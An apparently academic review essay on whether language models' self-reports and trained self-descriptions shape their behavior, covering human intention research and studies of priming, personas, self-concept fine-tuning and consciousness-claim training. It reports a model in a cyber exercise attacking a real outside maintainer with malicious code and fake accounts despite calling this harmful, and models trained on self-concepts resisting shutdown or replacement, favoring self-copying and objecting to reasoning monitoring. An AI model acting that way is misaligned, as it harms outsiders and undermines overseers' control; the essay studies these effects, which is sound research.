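*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests with about 55,000 participants in total. Its measure of the effect was *d*, the difference between two groups' average behavior divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. Asking people whether they intended or expected to do something had a small average effect of 0.24 on their later behavior, which fell to 0.15 after the researchers allowed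 for studies that had probably gone unpublished. The effect was larger for socially desirable behavior and for things that were easy to do. For risky or undesirable behavior, such as illegal drug use, the estimate was −0.05 and could easily have been zero.

These experiments randomize who is asked for a prediction but not what they predict, so they can't show that the content of a prediction changes behavior. All 32 students whom Greenwald and colleagues asked about voting said that they would vote. Comparing them with students who weren't asked can't show what would have happened if some had predicted that they would stay at home. The researchers also asked everyone who said yes for the most important reason to vote, and thinking of a reason might have increased turnout even if predicting had no effect.

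Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main explanations of the effect. One was that the question brings a person's existing attitude to mind. Another was that imagining the behavior makes it seem more likely or easier to carry out. The third, cognitive dissonance, is the closest to McGeer's account. It says that people feel uncomfortable when they fail to live up to a standard, and change their behavior to avoid the feeling. The effect was no larger in studies where the researchers judged that people would feel more discomfort, but this test was indirect because it relied on the researchers' ratings rather than participants' reports.

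Comparing question types also doesn't show that commitment matters. Asking people what they intend invites a commitment more directly than asking what they expect, but intention questions had an average effect of only 0.12, compared with 0.29 for prediction questions. The difference was not statistically significant, so it isn't strong evidence against the commitment view either.

### Changing what people intend

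Experiments that change people's intentions give better evidence than observation alone. In observational studies, intentions and behavior have an average correlation of .53, according to figures that McDermott (2016) cites, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behavior. But a common cause could explain this correlation, since someone who enjoys running will both intend to run and run.

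Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that avoided the problem. Each one randomly assigned some people to a treatment that made their intentions significantly stronger than those of a control group, then compared what the two groups did. On average, the treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behavior by *d* = 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group and did more of the intended behavior than about 64%.

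In *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb use this result to warn that changing a good predictor of behavior may not change the behavior much. The warning is sound, but the figures fit a causal role for intentions better than it suggests. With a correlation of .53, people whose intentions differ by one standard deviation differ in behavior by about 0.53 standard deviations on average. If that whole relationship were causal, changing intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behavior by 0.53 × 0.66 = 0.35 standard deviations, almost exactly the change measured in the experiments.

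This agreement could be partly coincidence, because the correlation and the experimental effects come from different studies. The treatments may also have changed behavior by means other than intentions. For example, a program that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how, and those skills could change their behavior on their own. McDermott considers the experimental evidence less convincing than the correlation and notes that a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau gave a contrasting result.

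Still, these experiments are the best evidence here that a state people can report also influences what they do. But they are about the intention behind the report, and don't show that saying "I will exercise" has any effect of its own.

### Commitments without a lasting self

François Kammerer and Keith Frankish have proposed an account of introspection that could include machines. According to Zakharova's *Missing the Subject*, they define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information for "online behavioral control", meaning control of what it is doing at the time. The definition doesn't require consciousness. The information must be available to guide behavior, but the system doesn't have to use it, so a model could meet the definition without ever regulating itself.

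Zakharova argues that introspection requires, among other things, a subject who persists over time. Each step of a conversation with a language model is a separate processing event, and different data centers may handle different steps. A model's consistent persona therefore doesn't prove that there is a continuing self, just as a fictional character's detailed diary doesn't prove that the character exists. The objection seems even more serious for commitments than for introspection, since someone has to be there later to keep a commitment. But a company can honor a contract after everyone who signed it has left, because the document and the company's procedures remain. Similarly, a model's weights persist between conversations and the text persists within one, so these could in principle carry a commitment forward without a self like a person's.

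Zakharova next objects that introspection should leave no doubt about whose state it is. A person who feels a pain can't wonder whether it is someone else's. A model that infers its sampling temperature from a piece of text could be wrong about whose temperature it is, since another model could have written the text. This counts against a special kind of self-knowledge, but it matters less for whether a self-description can guide what a model does. Anscombe's shopper can follow a list his wife wrote as easily as one he wrote himself, and a model might be guided by a self-description that came from its developer.

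Zakharova also objects that many complex systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. If so, even a self-description that clearly controlled a model's behavior would not prove that the model introspects. McGeer and Pettit would require more than a thermostat has even for self-regulation, since a thermostat responds to its setting without representing it as a standard the room ought to meet. A model can easily write that it ought to be honest, but it could have learned that sentence from text people wrote, without using the standard to correct its behavior.

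## Whether a statement made earlier in a conversation changes the next action

After a model writes a sentence such as "I stick to my own judgment", the sentence stays in its context window. This is the most direct way a self-report can affect behavior. It doesn't require the model to hold a standard or have a lasting picture of itself, since the model may act consistently with the sentence simply because people in its training text usually act consistently with what they say. This kind of influence is called priming, in which something recently seen or said affects what comes next without any instruction to act on it.

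### Asking about a task before setting it

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues looked for this influence in 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model did four tasks:

- **Risk-taking.** In each of 20 rounds of a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. Every card added to its winnings, but a hidden loss card would wipe out the round.
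- **Sycophancy**, or giving in to a user's opinion. The model answered 52 moral dilemmas with "yes" or "no", then answered each again after the user had suggested the opposite.
- **Honesty.** The model answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again on seeing its answer.
- **Implicit bias.** The model assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups.

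Before the task, the model filled in one of two types of questionnaire. One was a standard personality test with 44 general statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The other was based on psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, which predicts an action from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. The model rated its agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about a policy for the coming task, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently". Each task had two versions of this second questionnaire with contrasting policies, such as a loss-averse and a gain-seeking strategy in the card game. The model received no instruction to act on its answers.

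The researchers ran both versions under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, which gave 54 runs per model on each task. They then correlated the model's ratings of a policy with how closely its behavior fitted that policy. A positive correlation means the model acted more in line with the policies it endorsed more strongly.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, this correlation averaged +0.40 on the three tasks where intentions should matter (all but implicit bias). For the personality test, it was at most +0.07 on any of the three. The average across all four tasks varied widely by model. It was +0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to act against the policies it endorsed.

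The models' correlation of +0.40 was calculated across runs of a single model, half of them about one policy and half about the other. It therefore measures something different from the human correlation between intentions and behavior, which is calculated across people with different intentions. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that +0.40 is within the range found in people, for whom one large review gives a correlation of about .47. On sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the models' runs fell into two separate clusters, one for each policy, with no steady trend inside either. The correlation on those tasks therefore mostly reflects the difference between the policy a model preferred and the one it didn't. Only the card game had a gradual trend, and its correlation was just +0.22.

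### Moving the questionnaire to another conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questionnaire and the task in different conversations, which rules out priming but not a common cause.

The last two columns of the table show how well the models' ratings and behavior in one arrangement matched those in the other.

| Task | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of ratings | Consistency of behavior |
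|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

The correlation disappeared for sycophancy. The models still gave fairly similar ratings, but they behaved very differently without the questionnaire. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave in to the user after filling it in, but gave in on at least three-quarters of the dilemmas without it. A developer who tested for sycophancy right after asking about it would have badly underestimated how often these models give in.

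The researchers also measured how far switching the policy moved the ratings and how far it moved the behavior, both in standard deviations (*d*), and divided one by the other:

*R* = |*d*| for ratings / |*d*| for behavior.

If *R* is below 1, the behavior moved more than the ratings did, which the researchers take as a sign of priming. *R* was 0.12 for sycophancy, 0.56 for the card game, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. Ranking the tasks by the absolute strength of their correlation in separate conversations gives the same order. This match supports the researchers' account, but with only four tasks it would occur by chance one time in 24.

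Kocielnik and colleagues' best evidence for a common cause comes from the honesty task, but most of it comes from a few models. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of +0.86 or more on this task, while seven others had +0.15 or less. The two honesty policies, reporting well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are also not opposites, so the study could not use one of its checks. The researchers call the result provisional. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

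The researchers conclude that a shared state of the model produces both its self-reports and its behavior. But results from separate sessions can't show whether the two have a common cause or an internal self-representation steers the behavior, so the correlation that remains for honesty is consistent with either explanation.

### The model's answer and the question it answered

The averages for sycophancy and the card game give a clearer picture of priming than the correlations do.

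| What came earlier in the conversation | Dilemmas on which models gave in | Cards turned over per round |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 55% | 8.9 |
| General personality test | 17% | 13.2 |
| Questions about judging independently, or about a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain, or about a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |

The researchers chose which questionnaire each run contained, so these differences are effects of that choice. They are good evidence that earlier text in a conversation can change what a model does next, even when nobody tells the model to act on it. But removing a whole exchange removes both the researchers' questions and the model's answers, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered.

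The model could easily have treated the questions as instructions. A model that has just read ten or more statements about following independent judgment can guess what the researchers want. One statement it had to rate begins "There is an expectation placed on me" and attributes the expectation to someone else. People who design questionnaires for humans worry about the same problem, but language models have had far more training than human respondents in working out what the writer of a prompt wants.

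Two details of the sycophancy results also suggest that most of the effect came from the questions rather than from the models' answers. After the questions about independent judgment, the rate of giving in was zero in 99.7% of runs, and models that endorsed independence less strongly had no higher rate than the rest. Kocielnik and colleagues also compared matched pairs of runs that differed only in the policy. If the answers mattered, a model that rated independence far above deference should have changed its behavior more between the two runs than a model that rated them about equally, but the correlation between the rating gap and the change in behavior was −0.02.

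The same comparison for the card game gave a correlation of +0.46. The more the stated intention to seek gains exceeded the stated intention to avoid losses, the larger the difference in cards turned over tended to be. This makes the card game a better candidate than sycophancy for an effect of the answer itself, although the sycophancy results are more dramatic. The evidence is still only a correlation, because the researchers chose the questions but did not set the models' ratings. A model that is more easily swayed by wording might change both its ratings and its play more.

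The personality test results give some reason to doubt that the questions worked simply as instructions. The test has no items about card games or moral dilemmas, but models that had taken it gave in much less often and turned over more cards. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering any questions about oneself makes traits and values more prominent, which then influences the text that follows. That would be an effect of self-description in a loose sense. But the study had no runs that began with a questionnaire on an unrelated subject, such as geography, so the cause could also be the length of the exchange or the atmosphere of a psychology experiment.

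The results depend on the baseline. Compared with no questionnaire, even the questions about deferring made models give in less, which would be surprising if they worked as an instruction to defer. Compared with the personality test, both sets of questions had the expected effect. Questions about independence lowered the rate of giving in from 17% to 0%, and questions about deference raised it to 43%. In the card game, the loss-averse questions lowered the number of cards by 5.1 and the gain-seeking questions raised it by 5.7. There may therefore be two effects, one from answering any questionnaire and another from the policy it covers.

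Greenwald and colleagues' voting experiment had the same limitation. To isolate the effect of the model's answer, a researcher would have to keep the questions the same and change only the answer. A further control would keep the words the same and change who appears to have said them.

### Endorsing fairness and sorting words by stereotype

On the implicit bias task, the correlation was negative in both arrangements. Read quickly, −0.59 seems to mean that the more firmly a model intends to be unbiased, the more biased it becomes. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 6 and its intention to sort them quickly and intuitively at 3, and that 80% of its sorting follows stereotypes whichever policy it has just rated. Its behavior then fits the policy it endorses 20% of the time and the policy it doesn't endorse 80% of the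 time. Over many runs this gives a strong negative correlation, although the sorting never changed. (The numbers are invented, but the models' sorting was in fact almost identical with and without the questionnaire.)

Priming can't explain this result, because the correlation was about the same in separate conversations. The result is also the opposite of what one would expect if stated intentions steered behavior. Even with their own endorsement of fairness earlier in the conversation, the models sorted the words as they would have without it.

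Kocielnik and colleagues compare the pattern to people who show a bias more when they try hard to suppress it. They think that safety training taught the models to speak against bias without removing the associations they had learned from text, so the statements and the sorting both reflect the models' training. This is plausible and fits the finding that the pattern was strongest in the two Claude models. But a common origin in training doesn't imply a common cause inside the model, because one part of the training could have produced the statements and another the associations.

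The task may also be unfair as a test of intentions. The prompt requires the model to attach a group label to every word and forbids any comment, so a model that objected could not say so. However, it mostly did not divide the pleasant and unpleasant words evenly between the groups, which the prompt allowed.

### Personas that change the self-report

Giving a model a character to play is a common way to change how it describes itself. In another part of their study, Kocielnik and colleagues began each conversation with one of 30 short character descriptions, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower". The characters made the models' self-reports more consistent across sessions. For instance, the correlation between a model's openness scores on the personality test in matching sessions rose from +0.01 to +0.61.

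These steadier self-reports did not predict the models' behavior any better. None of the nine models that had lacked a positive correlation in separate conversations gained one. For honesty, the average correlation fell from +0.53 to +0.38, mainly because it weakened in the few models where it had been strong.

In an earlier study by much of the same team, *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used personas chosen to shift particular traits. They gave 12 models personality questionnaires and a similar set of tasks. Without personas, only about 24% of the possible links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers prompted the models to be agreeable, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply (regression coefficient 3.95, *p* < .001). Agreeable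 people tend to conform more, but the models' sycophancy did not rise significantly (coefficient 0.03, *p* = .67). Other personas had little or inconsistent effect on behavior.

A prompt can therefore change what a model says about itself without changing the related behavior, much as some steering vectors change only reported risk-taking. This is evidence against the idea that behavior automatically follows self-description. It is weaker evidence about whether a model's own statements affect its next action, because Han and colleagues gave the questionnaires and the tasks in separate sessions. When the models were given the dilemmas, they had not just written that they were agreeable.

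The persona result is hard to reconcile with the finding that an ordinary personality test cut the rate of giving in from 55% to 17%. A model's own answers may influence it more than a description written by someone else. The results could also differ because the test and the persona prompts differ in length and in how they set the scene. The two studies used mostly different models, so comparing their results cannot show which explanation is right.

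### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

A serious incident in 2026 shows how far a model's actions can diverge from its stated judgment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model was supposed to attack only a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how it also tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had no connection with the test. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

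Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. When a long task outgrows a model's context window, a summary of the work so far replaces the full transcript. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

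After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with all 16 additions. When the researchers also told it not to attack, in a new section of the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition prevented most attacks, while the researchers detected no effect on whether it attacked from adding facts that made the attack plainly wrong. This fits the suspicion that the questionnaires worked partly as instructions.

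The questions and the continued task were separate continuations of the same summary, so the model's answers were not in its context when it attacked. The experiment therefore shows that being able to make the right judgment when asked is not enough to prevent the attack, but it doesn't show that stating the judgment has no influence on the next action. Järviniemi and colleagues could test that influence by having the model answer first and then continue the task in the same conversation.

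These answers were also not self-predictions, because the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, whether an attack would cause harm and whether it was within scope. A model can answer all of these correctly and still expect to attack, just as a driver can say that speeding is dangerous without claiming that she never speeds. Mythos 5 therefore failed at control, not self-knowledge. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this resembles monitoring without control, except that the model was assessing its situation and not its own thinking.

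In many runs, the judgment may not have arisen during the task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the models did consider the question, they often dismissed it. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project included a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave that answer more often the further it had got with the task.

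The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. If they are right, the course of action influenced the statement, which is the reverse of self-regulation. They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect and that they relied on written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decisions.

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but its reasoning suggested that it more often suspected its alignment was being tested, which may partly explain its restraint.

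Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. In one run Opus 5 wrote that such an attack was "categorically out of scope and not something I will do", and it did not go on to carry one out. The training that made Opus 5 hold back could also have produced that statement. To find out whether the statement affected what the model did next, a researcher would have to delete or change it and let the model continue.

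## Whether training in a new self-description changes behavior

A self-description in the context window lasts only for that conversation, but training can store one in the weights. Betley and colleagues trained a behavior first and then asked the model to describe itself. Other researchers have trained the description first and then checked whether the model's behavior changes to match.

### From a description to the behavior

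In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The test prompts were in English and asked the model to respond as Pangolin, without mentioning German. Training on one sentence about each chatbot, repeated 300 times, had no clear effect. With 300 different wordings, the model followed the descriptions 17% of the time across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training. Models were better at recalling a description than at acting on it, and small models were the worst at acting on it.

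The prompt had to tell the model to play Pangolin, so Pangolin's description is not yet a self-description. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the missing step with an imaginary Brad Pitt who has lost his memory. He reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medication for a severe illness, but he won't look for the medication until he realizes he may be Brad Pitt.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether training a model on a description of a behavior makes the behavior easier to learn. They trained GPT-4o on questions and answers about three chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained this model and an ordinary GPT-4o on examples of such writing that never mentioned Axolotl, in seven rounds with a rising share of vowel words. The model trained on the descriptions was using vowel words half the time after four rounds,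 while the ordinary model needed all seven. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no such benefit.

If the model used more vowel words because it took itself to be Axolotl, it should also have called itself Axolotl more often. It did after the first two rounds. It then used the name less and less, apart from one spike, even as its use of vowel words kept rising. By the sixth round, it used the name less than it had before seeing any examples. Imran and colleagues suggest that it may have forgotten the earlier training. Whatever the reason, the later gains did not depend on the model's calling itself Axolotl. The description may just have made one way of writing easier to find. A model trained on descriptions of other behaviors would have been a better comparison than the ordinary GPT-4o, which had learned no descriptions.

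### Five answers to what "I" refers to

A language model could use "I" to mean its weights, the process now running, the family of models it belongs to, its objective or its preferences. The answer affects what an event means for the model. For example, deleting one version destroys the self if "I" means that version's weights, but removes only part of it if "I" means the whole family. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained models to give each of these five answers and tested what else changed.

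They wrote a definition for each self-conception that covers what the model is, what else counts as the same self, what would turn it into a different self and when it ends. For example, a model defined as its weights ends when no copy of them remains, while a model defined as a running process ends with that process, even if another process picks up the same conversation. From each definition they produced 1,200 short dialogues in which the model answers a user's questions about its identity. They fine-tuned five open models on each set, which gave 25 trained models.

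Claude Opus 5 checked every question and answer to keep out preferences, desires, intentions, actions, value judgments and claims of consciousness. A model could therefore learn from the dialogues when it would end, but not that ending is bad or that it should try to prevent it. If it objects to its own end after this training, the objection must come from elsewhere, most likely from what it learned before. This safeguard may have a small gap, because each base model also wrote reasoning to accompany its training answers, and Hao and Ho do not describe a similar check of that reasoning.

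In the main test, a prompt tells the model that it is a deployed record-checking system and describes a proposed change that would end one aspect of it. One change would replace its parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Another would end its running process and start a new one. The prompt says that the operator leaves the decision to the model, and most versions add that both options meet the team's requirements. The percentages of decisions that rejected the change are averages of the rates that Hao and Ho publish for each of the five models.

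| Trained to identify with | Replace parameters | End process | Retire model family | Replace objective | Replace preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base models) | 53% | 29% | 39% | 69% | 97% |
| Weights | 71% | 11% | 52% | 52% | 74% |
| Running process | 59% | 62% | 72% | 85% | 90% |
| Model family | 5% | 3% | 82% | 33% | 41% |
| Objective | 11% | 4% | 38% | 69% | 64% |
| Preferences | 23% | 9% | 71% | 76% | 91% |

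Hao and Ho write in their main text that training raised rejection of the change that would end the model's own "self" by 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24 percentage points over the base models, in the order of the table's rows. The table instead shows increases of 18, 32 and 43 points for the first three, no change for the objective and a fall of 6 points for preferences. The figures in the text are close to those from a different comparison, between the models trained on one self-conception and those trained on the other four.

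That comparison is arguably more useful. All 25 models had the same amount of training, in the same format and on the same subject, so differences among them should come from which self-conception they learned. A comparison with the base models also includes the training's other effects, and in most cases training made models readier to approve changes. For example, Gemma trained to identify with the running process rejected a restart 22% of the time, while Gemma models with the other four self-conceptions rejected it at most 6% of the time. This is the predicted effect, but because the base model rejected the restart 100% of the time, a comparison with the base model alone would suggest the opposite.

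The base rates are also less reliable than they appear. Before training, gpt-oss declined to answer most of these questions and reached a decision about its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts. For preferences, the base models already rejected the change almost every time, so training could raise that rate very little.

### Why a general shift does not explain the pattern

Rejection fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the change would not end the self that the model had learned. If talking at length about its identity had made a model more self-protective in general, or more like the computers in films that refuse to be switched off, it would have rejected every proposal more often, whichever self-conception it had learned. The clearest example is the models trained to identify with their family, which rejected the retirement of the family about twice as often as the base models did but almost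 always agreed to the deletion of their own parameters.

Neither a general dislike of change nor general damage from fine-tuning can explain that combination. Either might raise or lower a whole row of the table, but neither would make the largest increases fall in different columns for different definitions. In four of the five columns, the models trained to identify with the thing being changed rejected the change more often than any other trained models did. The exception is the objective, where the models trained to identify with the running process and with preferences rejected the change more often than those trained to identify with the objective.

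The process-trained models also fit the pattern less well elsewhere. They rejected the retirement of the family 33 points more often than the base models, as large an increase as for the ending of their own process. They rejected four of the five changes more often than the base models, so they seem to have shifted toward rejecting changes in general as well as the ending of their own process in particular.

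Another possibility is that the models looked for words they had learned to associate with "I". In a second test, they chose three things to carry over to a new deployment. Weights-trained models put their exact parameter values first in 90% of responses, compared with 5% for the base models. But family-trained models included the "archive of earlier checkpoints" in their top three only 5% of the time. When Hao and Ho changed the option to "the current model series", followed by a mention of its archived versions and planned successors, family-trained models included it 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the base models. Hao and Ho argue that an archive is a poor stand-in for a family, since the family continues without it. This is reasonable, but word matching could also explain the result.

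A third test gives better evidence that the models used what the definitions imply. Models were asked to approve or reject a proposal to shut them down, delete their parameters and give their work to another system. Weights-trained models approved in 74% of decisions when the other system was an exact copy, and in 18% when it was unrelated. If they had only linked the word "parameters" to themselves, they should have objected in both cases, since both proposals would delete their parameters. But an exact copy preserves the same numbers. A process cannot survive this way, and process-trained models rarely approved either proposal (11% and 5%). The base models did not favor the copy. They approved replacement by the copy 47% of the time and by the unrelated system 58% of the time.

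### Copies and successors

Hao and Ho think the most important result for safety is that some models also became more willing to have themselves copied. The models whose learned self can exist in several places at once approved a pointless copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of responses, compared with 15% for the base models. However, their approval of copying an unrelated system also rose, from zero to between 16% and 29%, so their preference for copying themselves over others grew only from 15 percentage points to between 20 and 27. The effect also varied by model. Gemma, which accounted for nearly all of the base models' 15%, approved copying itself less often after training.

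The researchers also asked the models to configure a successor. The base models almost always chose one that would see itself as a separate individual and follow the operator. Models trained to identify with their family, objective or preferences chose a successor that would see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of responses. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the prompt they publish leaves the decision to the model and contains no instruction about which option to pick, so the result shows a changed preference rather than disobedience.

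None of the models had tools or access to their own weights. They picked options in imagined situations and gave a brief reason. Hao and Ho used only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

### Training a model to say that it is conscious

Before Hao and Ho varied what "I" refers to, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026, *Consciousness Cluster*) varied what the model says about itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claims to be a conscious AI with feelings. They then tested it for 20 preferences that the training examples did not cover. They take no position on whether any model is conscious.

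The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also objected to people monitoring its reasoning, asked for lasting memory and more autonomy, and said it deserved moral consideration. It showed no clear change in its attitude to having a physical body or to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions but less strongly.

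The researchers trained other copies to make different claims about themselves, such as that they were not conscious or that they were running on a toaster. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors reports no significant difference between the toaster model's behavior and the original's. Training a model to make a strange claim about itself is therefore not enough to give it these preferences. A reader suspected that the effect came from training GPT-4.1 on answers it would never have written. The author repeated the training with answers the model had generated itself, and the effect was stronger. The author suggests that the effect grew because the new answers were longer and contained more about consciousness.

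Besides asking the model for its opinions, Chua and colleagues tested how it acted in tasks. In one task, a simulated user worked with the model on a proposal to analyze language models' reasoning for safety purposes. When the user asked the model for its own contribution, it sometimes added clauses that would limit this monitoring and protect the privacy of models' reasoning. It made the changes openly, and the researchers do not count them as misaligned.

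These edits are only slightly closer to conduct than a choice between labeled options, because a request to contribute to a proposal is also a request for an opinion. The models acted on their new preferences only when the researchers explicitly prompted them to. They kept helping with tasks that they said conflicted with those preferences, and the researchers saw no attempts to undermine the work. The models that Weckauff and colleagues trained to claim consciousness showed a similar gap between self-ratings and conduct.

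### Where the new preferences come from

Another reader of the paper asked the original GPT-4.1 how good or bad various things would be for a "conscious AI". It rated deletion of the AI's weights as very bad and moral consideration as very good. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the results for the trained model, although they came from a single answer to a single prompt. The reader concluded that the preferences were hardly new, because GPT-4.1 already had views about how people should treat a conscious AI and had only been trained to describe itself as one.

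This explanation makes the preferences less mysterious, but it still gives the self-description a part in producing them. The original model had the same views about conscious AIs but did not apply them to itself because it lacked the premise that it was conscious. Hao and Ho's results have a similar structure if their models already associated an agent's end with something to resist and learned from the training what their own end would be.

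It is harder to rule out that the trained model is playing a part. A system prompt telling GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences in mostly the same directions as fine-tuning did, and shifted them further. An actor playing a frightened man will say he wants to escape, and may even try a locked door on the stage, but he won't leave the theater. A model that expresses distress about monitoring and adds a privacy clause on request, but otherwise works as before, behaves much like that actor. But if a model plays the same part in every conversation, the resulting behavior matters whether or not the model has the feelings it expresses.

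One of the paper's authors suggested the reverse experiment, training a model to value the privacy of its reasoning and then asking whether it is conscious. If it began to say yes, the claim to be conscious and the preferences would seem to be parts of one character, any of which can bring out the rest. The claim would then have no special role in causing the preferences.

### Effects on ordinary dialogue

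In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) tested whether such training changes how models handle ordinary questions. They had five small models answer 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?" The original version of each model scored the answers for how strongly they expressed feelings and a sense of self, and the training reinforced the answers with high scores. The researchers also trained a second set of models with the scores reversed. One model from the first set described anxiety about ceasing to exist, while its counterpart said it had no self and felt nothing.

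The two sets differed much less on standard tests. The models that expressed feelings answered correctly 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more often on questions that mostly came with a user's opinion, and scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower on a test of common misconceptions. When a user questioned their answers, the Llama and Gemma models changed them more often (by 2.9 and 1.6 points), while the three Qwen models showed no clear difference. So a large change in how a model talks about itself can leave most of its other answers nearly the same.

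Most of these tests have little to do with feelings, so the effects would likely be small even if self-descriptions strongly influenced behavior related to feelings. The study also can't show that claiming to have feelings leads to a wish to survive, because the training criteria included self-preservation. Each comparison is between two models trained in opposite directions, so a difference could come from either one.

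### What else the training may change

The clearest effect on something other than opinions comes from a study whose training text hardly described the model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on about 340 brief reactions to everyday events. One version used the reactions of someone who feels incapable, and another used those of someone who feels capable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

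The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the "incapable" models gave this option 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability. They knew as much as the "capable" models but were more likely to hold back. The training text had no factual questions in it, and the phrase "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" replies. Giving a model the belief in a prompt reproduced most of the effects on behavior, which suggests that they came from the belief and not from some accident of fine-tuning. (Wu and colleagues measured the probability of each option and did not have the models write answers.)

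It is less certain that the belief was about the model itself. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a man called Sam, the training still produced about 75% to 81% of the shift on their questionnaire. With either presentation, judgments about the model, Sam and a third person who never appeared in the training changed by similar amounts. The models seem to have learned an outlook on people in general, which they also applied to themselves.

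The same could be true of Hao and Ho's models. When three of the five models configured a successor for an unrelated system, they made almost the same choices as they did for their own successors. They may have learned a general view of what makes any AI system the same system over time, and applied it to themselves. Asking them whether to approve the deletion of another system's parameters would help to show whether they learned this general view or something specific to themselves.

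Training can also change behavior without the self-description causing the change. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning often acts like a steering vector. In Wu and colleagues' study, adding a single direction to an untrained model's activations produced up to 30% to 60% of the effect of training. If training a model to call itself conscious pushes it toward the concept of a humanlike character, that push could be a common cause of both the claim to be conscious and the objection to being shut down.

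Hao and Ho's results are the hardest to explain this way, because a single push toward humanlike behavior would not make one model defend its weights and another defend its family. They are good evidence that the content of a trained self-description can affect the choices a model states. But they do not show that the reports models give without such training have any influence. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, a model's description of itself as risk-seeking was a by-product of training on choices. Whatever state underlies that description could be much weaker than one produced by 1,200 dialogues on a single subject, and it might not affect the choices.

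The decisions also differ in whether they require a self-description. To judge whether deleting some weights would end it, a model needs a description of what it is. But it can choose between a gamble and a sure payment by comparing the two options, without describing itself as risk-seeking. A closer test would train a risk-seeking model to describe itself as cautious and see whether it gambled less, though the training could also change its choices directly, as in the fixed-point problem.

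## Whether the internal states behind self-reports also control behavior

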